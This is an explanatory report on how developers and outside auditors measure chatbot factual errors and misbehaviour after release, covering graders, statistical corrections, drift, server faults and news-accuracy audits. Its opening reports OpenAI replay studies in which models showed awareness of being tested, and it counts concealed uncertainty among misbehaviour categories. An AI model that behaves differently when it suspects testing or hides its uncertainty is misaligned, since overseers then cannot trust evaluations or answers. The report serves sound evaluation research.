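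Later models may also notice replays more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap between those sessions and the replays may come from differences between the models. Simulated coding tools also give a model more chances to notice something odd than a chat does.

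In those replays, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra received 57% fewer, so the models' stated awareness of testing doesn't explain Astra's better result.

### Public conversations as a substitute

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, tests how well WildChat can replace the private conversations that outsiders can't replay. WildChat contains a million conversations, dated April 2023 to May 2024, from people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with live rates in 19 categories.

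The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. In a similar comparison with three of the models, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to spot large differences, but not to choose between two similar versions.

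The predictions were worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tool use, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably dominate that figure, because it is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report for misaligned behaviour as a whole. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short. About two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

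Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Hiding the reasoning would matter much less for ordinary factual errors, because a grader can check whether a claim is true without it.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Anthropic researchers had assessed 11 of these models using invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 agreed almost perfectly. An outsider could rank models by factual errors in the same way, although many of the prompts are now three years old. Only the companies could check whether the ranking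 holds for their current users.

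## Grading live answers without an answer key

If someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact, nobody has written a reference answer to compare the reply with. Measuring the error rate on live traffic therefore requires a substitute for the answer key. The usual substitutes differ in cost and speed:

| Method | What the answer is compared with | Main cost | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
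| Search-based grader | Web pages | Model calls, plus 3 to 107 searches per answer | Normally after the user has read the answer |
| Document check | Documents the product retrieved | About one model call | Normally after the user has read the answer |
| Repeated answers | The model's other answers to the same question | Several extra answers | Before or after, depending on the product |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Very little, once trained | While the model is writing |
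| Human review | Whatever the reviewer can find | Staff time | Hours or days later |
| User feedback | What the user knows or finds out | Almost nothing | Later, if at all |

### Checking claims by web search

A search-based grader splits an answer into claims, as FActScore does, and checks each one against web pages. One such grader, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten search results.

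In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it made the models look less accurate than they were. One reason is that a true claim counts as unsupported if the web search finds nothing about it. When the team checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points.

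Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, found the opposite problem when they compared six search-based graders, including their own, on two sets of labelled claims. The graders passed between 36% and 66% of the unsupported claims, depending on the grader and the set. VeriScore passed about half, whereas Amatya and colleagues' audit implies a rate of roughly one in twenty. The two teams used different claims, labels and search setups, any of which could explain the gap. Developers therefore can't rely on a grader's published accuracy and have to measure it on their own traffic.

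The best version of EAVer caught more unsupported claims than SAFE, an older grader, with far fewer searches. SAFE ran 107 searches per answer and passed about 65% of unsupported claims. EAVer groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low. Its best version ran about 3.1 searches per answer and passed 42% of unsupported claims on one dataset and 36% on the other.

A grader also needs a rule for claims it can't settle. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasive chatbots, 12,681 claims received truth scores from 0 to 100, and a claim had to score above 50 to count as accurate. By that rule, 4.3% were inaccurate. But more than half of those (284 of 545) scored exactly 50, so counting them as accurate would have cut the error rate to 2.1%.

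### What OpenAI's 75% agreement shows

OpenAI validated its search-based grader for GPT-5 by having people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

The result is good evidence that the grader wasn't just a poor imitation of human checkers. If the grader and the checkers were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. But agreement alone doesn't show how many errors the grader misses or how many correct claims it flags. If 5% of claims are wrong, a grader that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

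The 75% agreement figure also depends on which claims people checked. In OpenAI's chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims. In a random sample of such claims, those flags could account for only about half of the 25% disagreement. People would also have had to reject claims that the grader accepted, amounting to at least 12% of the sample, which is hard to reconcile with the grader finding more errors than people did. The sample therefore probably contained extra flagged claims. Adding them is a sensible way to test a grader, but it means that the 75% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

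This validation would have missed some mistakes. People judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so they couldn't catch errors in sentences it skipped. Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal cases where the grader and the people were both wrong, perhaps because they trusted the same web page. OpenAI gives one agreement figure for all the models, so readers can't tell whether the grader was equally accurate on each.

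### Checking against retrieved documents

Many products retrieve documents before answering, and a grader can compare the answer with those documents. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, calls this by far the easier case, because the evidence is stored with the answer. Simple code can also flag warning signs at no cost, such as a number that appears in the answer but not in the documents, but it raises false alarms when the model has correctly added two figures. All of these checks measure whether the answer is faithful to the documents, not whether it is true.

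The checks can be cheap. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models label about 34,000 short claims using passages from a Wikipedia page known to contain the answer. This cost about $50, or roughly a seventh of a cent per claim for both labels. The team then discarded every answer with a claim on which the two models disagreed, which removed about a quarter of the answers. Only after this step did the remaining labels differ from human ones about as much as two people's labels differ. A developer estimating an error rate can't discard disputed answers, because they are probably wrong more often than the rest.

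### Signals from the model itself

A model that hasn't learned a fact often gives a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy measures this variation. The developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups. The method needs no outside evidence, but generating five extra answers takes several times as much compute as generating the original. It also misses any error that the model repeats consistently.

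A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B:

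| Detector | AUC | Invented items caught when 10% of real ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with extra trained weights in the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes add almost no computation or delay, so a developer could run them on every answer. In principle, they can also stop an answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by making the model abstain whenever the probe's score was too high. Abstaining often enough to reduce errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for production use.

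The probes learned from labels made by an imperfect grader, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the grader found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A probe that detects invented items may also miss false relationships between real ones, such as when an answer credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery.

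### Human review

Dentan and colleagues' annotators checked about 350 claims an hour. At that rate, checking 1,000 live answers of eight claims each would take about 23 hours. But those annotators were checking short factual claims against a page that contained the answer, so reviewing live medical or legal answers would be much slower.

Human annotators aren't a perfect standard either. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with a grader that could use outside tools, on pairs of long factual answers whose correct ranking was known, and the grader chose correctly more often. Without those tools, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time with one prompt and 78% with a differently worded one.

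*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing people search results helped them detect hallucinations, which suggests that reviewers should be shown the evidence. They should still reach a verdict before seeing the grader's, so that their labels remain an independent check.

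Reviewers also need a precise definition of an error. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers from real conversations, or 31.4%. Only 157 of the 251 conflicted with facts about the world, which makes the factual error rate 19.6%. The rest contradicted the user's input or something earlier in the conversation.

### What users report

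Few users press the feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, and in 2% of conversations. People may overestimate how often they give feedback. Of the 526 people surveyed for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 115 said they gave it most times or every time they used ChatGPT.

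Users express dissatisfaction more often in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the tone of those messages and found a positive or, mostly, negative signal in about 8% of turns. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found negative feedback in 17%. Some of that feedback was unjustified, such as complaints after a model had rightly refused a request.

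User complaints can reveal problems that a grading model misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a grading model preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's. These figures are approximate because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human judgement on real conversations.

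But a complaint isn't necessarily about a factual error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the complaints and found that only 47.9% would apply to every user who asked the same question. The others reflected personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. Nam and colleagues also note that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. These findings don't show what share of factual errors users report.

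The share of errors that users report is probably small, and it can change. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. If 5% of answers contain an error, users notice a fifth of the errors, and they report 5% of those they notice, the developer receives one valid report per 2,000 answers. If a new version makes equally many errors but words them more convincingly, so that users notice only a tenth, the number of reports falls by half. A developer who treated the report rate as an error rate would wrongly conclude that the new version made half as many errors.

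Reports are better for finding individual mistakes, which can go into a test set of flagged conversations. A sudden rise in reports is worth investigating, but a fall is weak evidence of improvement.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A developer who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the measured rate. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Flags come from both faulty and correct answers:

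observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders.

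Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 5% of answers are faulty. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 400 of the 500 faulty ones and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. The observed fault rate is 8.75%, and 54% of the flags are false. If a new version lowers the true rate to 4%, the grader flags 320 faulty answers and 480 correct ones, so the observed rate is 8.0%. A 20% drop in the true rate appears as a 9% drop in the observed rate because the number of false flags hardly changes.

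The same effect may have made GPT-5's improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI's grader flagged 12.7% of o3's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's, a drop of 65%. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of each model's correct claims, the real drop in the error rate was 70%, and if it wrongly flagged 3%, the drop was 85%. The share of errors the grader caught doesn't affect these figures, as long as it was the same for both models. But if the grader caught 80% of both models' errors and wrongly flagged 5% of o3's correct claims and 1% of gpt-5-thinking's, the real drop would be only 57%.

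False flags matter more when the developer counts answers that contain errors rather than individual wrong claims. If a grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim, it will flag 7.7% of answers that consist of eight correct claims.

The correction fails if the grader never flags anything, because a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100% make the formula divide zero by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that reported no failures in one batch, but it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the answers.

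### Combining machine grades with human ones

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have checked, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose people check 500 random live answers and the grader above grades another 10,000. If the people are always right and 5% of answers are faulty, the 500 human grades alone estimate the fault rate with a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses all 10,500 answers but has a standard error of 1.43 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human grades alone.

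Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes allocating the human checks in a way that shortens the confidence interval.

Prediction-powered inference uses the machine grades differently. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it according to whether the small sample happened to contain unusually many or few flagged answers:

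estimate = human rate on the small sample + *λ* × (machine rate on the large sample − machine rate on the small sample)

For example, suppose people find errors in 6% of the 500 answers. The grader flags 9.6% of those answers but only 8.75% of the large sample, which suggests that the 500 were slightly worse than usual. With *λ* at 0.42, the estimate becomes 6 + 0.42 × (8.75 − 9.6), or about 5.6%. The grader's bias cancels because it affects both of the grader's rates equally.

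The original method sets *λ* at 1. A later version called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, chooses the value that minimises the variance. In this example the choice matters a great deal:

| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human grades alone | 0.97 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | 1.10 points |
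| PPI++, *λ* = 0.42 | 0.80 points |

The 10,000 machine grades thus improve the estimate about as much as 230 extra human grades would. Adding more machine grades would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 250 human ones. A better grader, one that caught 95% of faulty answers and wrongly flagged 1% of correct ones, would help much more. It would cut the standard error to 0.49 points, which would otherwise take nearly 2,000 human grades.

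PPI++ is also robust to a bad grader. If the grades are unrelated to the truth, *λ* falls to about zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human-checked answers. Those answers must be a random sample of the same traffic, so the developer can't just use conversations that users have complained about.

### When the grader treats two versions differently

Even when the same grader scores two versions, it can make the better one look worse if its accuracy differs between them. Suppose the old version has a true error rate of 5% and the new one 4.5%. The grader catches 80% of faulty answers from both, but it wrongly flags 5% of the old version's correct answers and 6% of the new version's, because the new answers are longer. The measured error rate then rises from 8.75% to 9.33%, although the true rate fell.

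Correcting both rates with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the old version enlarges the false difference between them. The old version's corrected rate is 5%, which is right, but the new version's is 5.8%. The correction divides the difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. A less accurate grader makes this divisor smaller, which enlarges the false difference further.

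Fiedler found a real case in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. According to the key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions. Two grading models working without the key put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying one shared correction to both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. PPI++, which used separately checked answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times the true margin.

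This was an extreme case, because both graders were close to guessing on Gemma's answers. But on mathematics, where the graders were much better and the models were almost equally accurate, Gemma's raw grades were still about four points lower. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. This requires people to check a random sample from both versions, which doubles the human work.

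### Which conversations reach the grader

Better grading can't correct for conversations that the developer never sees. OpenAI's replays, for example, left out Temporary Chats, most business use and users who don't share their data. If a share *s* of traffic is visible, then

live error rate = *s* × visible error rate + (1 − *s*) × hidden error rate

If a developer can see 60% of traffic, with an error rate of 5%, and the hidden 40% has an error rate of 8%, the overall rate is 6.2%. A developer who knows nothing about the hidden part can conclude only that the overall rate is between 3% and 43%. The hidden answers are unlikely to be all right or all wrong, but hidden traffic includes businesses and people discussing sensitive matters, who may well ask harder questions than everyone else.

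Opt-outs can also create a false trend. Suppose half of the visible answers go to students, with an error rate of 3%, and half go to lawyers, with an error rate of 9%. The visible error rate is 6%. If half of the lawyers then stop sharing their data, the visible rate falls to 5%, even though the answers are no more accurate. Reporting the rates for students and lawyers separately would show that neither had changed.

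If a developer keeps a conversation but removes a private report attached to it, a grader can't tell whether the answer "revenue rose by 4%" matches the report.

The developer still has to choose which of the visible conversations to grade. Langfuse suggests that grading 5% to 10% of traffic is usually enough to see a trend, but precision depends mainly on the number of answers graded, not their share of traffic. For a product that gives 2,000 answers a day, 5% is 100 answers. If the true error rate is 5%, a 95% interval from that sample would extend more than four percentage points on either side of the estimate, even with perfect grading. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) sensibly recommends tracking confidence intervals for live measurements.

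Langfuse also recommends grading every answer that a quick check flags, plus a sample of the rest. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the developer has to weight the results by each group's share of all answers. Suppose the check flags 10% of answers, and 30% of the flagged answers and 3% of the others are faulty. The overall rate is 5.7% (0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 3%). Pooling 1,000 flagged answers with 1,000 others without weighting would give 16.5%.

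A business that can't send its conversations to the model's developer can grade them itself. Langfuse's software can run on a company's own servers, but the conversations stay there only if the grading model runs there too. The business could then give the developer only the number of answers checked, the number found faulty, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

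## How error rates change after release

After release, a product's error rate can drift because users start asking different questions, facts about the world change, or the company alters the system. The error rate in a weekly sample of live answers combines all three effects, and each needs a different response.

### Three kinds of drift

In the earlier example with three question types, the old version got 2% of everyday questions wrong, 8% of specialist ones and 40% of obscure ones, and its error rate across all traffic was 5.4%. If obscure questions rise from 5% to 10% of traffic and everyday ones fall from 70% to 65%, the rate rises to 7.3%, even though the model answers every question as before. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists possible causes of such shifts, such as world events, the seasons and new third-party tools.

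A model's correct answer can become wrong when the facts change. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, journalists asked chatbots who the Pope was for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini each answered Francis in at least one test, and Copilot's answer also gave 21 April as the date of his death. Web search doesn't always help, because old pages stay online. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source.

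System changes include new model versions, new system prompts, changes to the search index and faults in the servers.

Any of these could also have produced the 7.3%. This would happen if changed facts raised the error rate on everyday questions from 2% to 4.7%, or if a server fault affected 4.3% of requests and made half of those answers wrong.

Sorting live answers by type separates the first kind of drift from the other two. If *wₖ* and *eₖ* are a type's share of traffic and error rate before the change, and *w′ₖ* and *e′ₖ* are the same quantities afterwards, then:

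change in live rate = Σ (*w′ₖ* − *wₖ*) *eₖ* + Σ *w′ₖ* (*e′ₖ* − *eₖ*)

The first sum measures how much the error rate changed because users asked different questions. In the example, the extra obscure questions add 2.0 points and the missing everyday ones subtract 0.1, and the net 1.9 points account for the whole rise. The second sum measures the combined effect of changes in the facts and changes to the system.

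### Rerunning fixed questions on the live system

A developer can tell whether a change in the error rate comes from the system or from outside it by asking the live product a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. These questions have to go through the same system prompt, search tool and servers as users' questions, since a test on a separate research system would miss faults in the live one. If the correct answers never change, neither users nor the news can affect the score, so a drop points to the system. A second set, about changing facts such as who holds an office, can also detect errors caused by news events, provided that someone updates the answer key before each run.

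| Cause | Overall live rate | Live rate by question type | Fixed set, permanent facts | Fixed set, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask different things | Changes | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Facts change | Changes | Changes | Steady | Changes |
| The system changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

In practice, the causes will be harder to tell apart than in this table. If everyday questions become harder, the error rate within that type rises, and the rise looks like the effect of one of the other causes. A fixed set also can't reveal a fault that affects only kinds of questions it lacks, such as those in long conversations.

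Replacing the grading model can also look like drift. Regrading a few hundred stored old answers with the new grader shows how much of the change in error rate came from the grader.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, performed on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved a lot. On questions that require combining several facts, the task closest to a test of factual reliability, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

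These results show that behaviour changed, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4 became less capable. Guessing would score about 51% on questions with two possible answers, and a model that always gave the same answer would also score about half on an even mix of primes and composites. A change in the model's default guess could therefore look like the loss of a skill. Both models also made more formatting mistakes in code, but badly formatted code may still contain a correct solution. The study compared two versions, so it measured the effect of updates and provides little evidence about how much an unchanged product varies.

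Chen, Zaharia and Zou found a drop of 33 points, which chance can't explain. They also measured how often a version disagreed with itself when asked the same question again, and the figures were 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That paper reviews several studies of drift and notes that none of them reports the smallest change it could have detected.

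A developer can estimate how much a score varies by chance by running an unchanged system twice on the same questions. If the two runs disagree on a share *d* of *n* questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of at most √(*d*/*n*). With 1,000 questions, that is 0.53 points at a disagreement rate of 2.8% and 0.84 points at 7.0%. Changes smaller than about 1.0 point in the first case or 1.6 points in the second would be hard to distinguish from chance.

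Monitoring is also harder for outsiders because a company can point the same model name at a new version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two tests can show that behaviour changed, but not when it changed or whether it had been fluctuating all along.

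### Variation within one deployment

OpenAI has compared how much error rates vary within a deployment with how much they change from one version to the next, though for misbehaviour rather than factual errors in general. It calculated weekly rates for each category of misbehaviour during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger than the change between versions. Above the 75th percentile the reverse was true, so the biggest changes came with new versions.

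OpenAI says it updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the weekly variation comes from changes to the system. Some is probably also due to chance. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if it spread them evenly. Five of the nine disallowed-content categories with published GPT-5 rates would then average fewer than two cases a week, and a count that low can easily double or fall to zero by chance. OpenAI left out weeks with unusually small samples, but the counts in these five categories are low even in an average week.

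Factual errors are more common, so chance would affect their measured rate much less. But what people ask would still shift, so a developer who compares the last week of an old version with the first week of a new one could mistake ordinary variation in the error rate for the effect of the update.

### Server faults that evaluations missed

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three faults in the software that runs the models:

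| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Degraded answers to some Claude Sonnet 4 requests | Fix from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional stray text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Rollback on 2 September |
| A bug in the compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25 August | The model could lose its most probable next word | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

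The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't report how any of the faults affected factual accuracy, but a model that loses its most probable next word could give a wrong name or date.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and an initial release to small groups. These missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with a routine change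 made that day.

Such a fault is hard to detect from the overall error rate. Suppose 5% of answers normally contain an error and the fault makes half of the affected answers wrong. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 5.4%. Rerunning 1,000 fixed questions would send about eight to the wrong servers and produce about four extra errors, which is too few to notice.

Breaking the results down by server would make the fault much easier to see. In a sample of 5,000 live answers, about 40 would come from the wrong servers, and about 20 of those would contain errors instead of the usual two. To find this, the developer has to record which server produced each answer and think to compare error rates between servers.

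The average also doesn't show that some users were affected more than others. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people got one degraded answer after another. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

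### News questions put to live products

Outsiders can't sample private conversations, but they can ask a live chatbot questions as any user can. Most repeated audits of this kind cover news, where facts change quickly.

For the EBU's study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, with little difference between the four products (18% to 22%). The overall figure is much higher because it also includes poor sourcing (31%), missing context (14%) and other faults.

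The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, so its own results can be compared over time. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The first drop is too large to put down to chance. The second is only about 1.6 standard errors, even assuming the answers are independent, so it could be due to chance.

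The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free versions in the second. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy didn't improve. The comparison therefore shows that the BBC got better answers overall, but not that any particular product improved for its users.

The results depend heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. If a later edition replaced five of the easiest of the 30 questions with five like the hardest, the overall rate would rise by five or six percentage points even if the chatbots stayed the same. The testers also asked the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and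 it may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeated its audit far more often. It takes ten false claims that are circulating online and asks about each in three ways. One question is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates someone trying to spread it, as Euronews (2025) describes. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots' results in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row below is the remainder:

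| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

False answers nearly doubled, but correct answers also became more common because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard had counted non-responses as failures in its monthly reports, and by that definition the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) nevertheless announced in its press release that the average "fail rate" had doubled.

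NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent news but also exposes them to propaganda sites. That explanation is consistent with chatbots no longer leaving questions unanswered. But the claims tested were different in the two years, so harder claims could account for part of the rise.

The failure rate seems to depend heavily on which claims are tested. It was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The June claims concerned events such as the Israel–Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, and NewsGuard (2025) explained that false reports about fast-moving events had spread before accurate ones were available. Eleven chatbots answering 30 questions each give 330 answers, but these cover only ten claims. If answers about the same claim have a correlation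 of 0.2, the 15-point drop has a standard error of almost 10 points, so it may only reflect easier claims in July.

In 2026 the audit became quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots repeated false claims at a rate of just over 28%. The latest edition, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), again covers 11 chatbots and ten claims.

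### The companies' objection to the questions

NewsGuard also worked on a separate test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. Google replied that such questions are "rare" and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo, whose search engine also offers AI answers, made a similar criticism.

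The objection holds for the level of the error rate, since few people ask why Ukraine bombed its own monastery, a question with a false premise. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported on an audit by Forum AI that used over 3,100 questions on a wider range of news. Nearly 36% of the answers to its election questions contained a factual error. The audit's questions and definition of failure differ too much from NPR's and the EBU's for the figures to form a trend.

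Unusual questions are less of a problem when an auditor is measuring change, as long as they are equally hard each time. The simplest way to ensure this is to repeat the same questions, but companies may fix the specific answers an auditor criticised. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Repeating NPR's 30 questions would therefore probably show an improvement that users with other questions wouldn't notice. An auditor could instead keep half of the questions secret and repeat those next time, and replace the other half with new ones.

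Error rates also depend on when a model is tested, because the evidence available online changes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles about them, and several models gave misinformation both times. NPR quotes a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack that found more inaccurate answers where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An auditor who tests a system on the day a rumour appears may therefore find a higher error rate than one who tests it a month later, even if the system stays the same.

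### Deciding when a change is real

A developer with weekly samples needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. A control chart plots each week's error rate against limits that it will rarely cross by chance, usually three standard errors on either side of the normal rate. With 5,000 independent graded answers a week and a normal rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.31 points and the limits are about 4.1% and 5.9%. If the underlying error rate stays the same, a result will fall outside the limits about one week in 370, or once every seven years.

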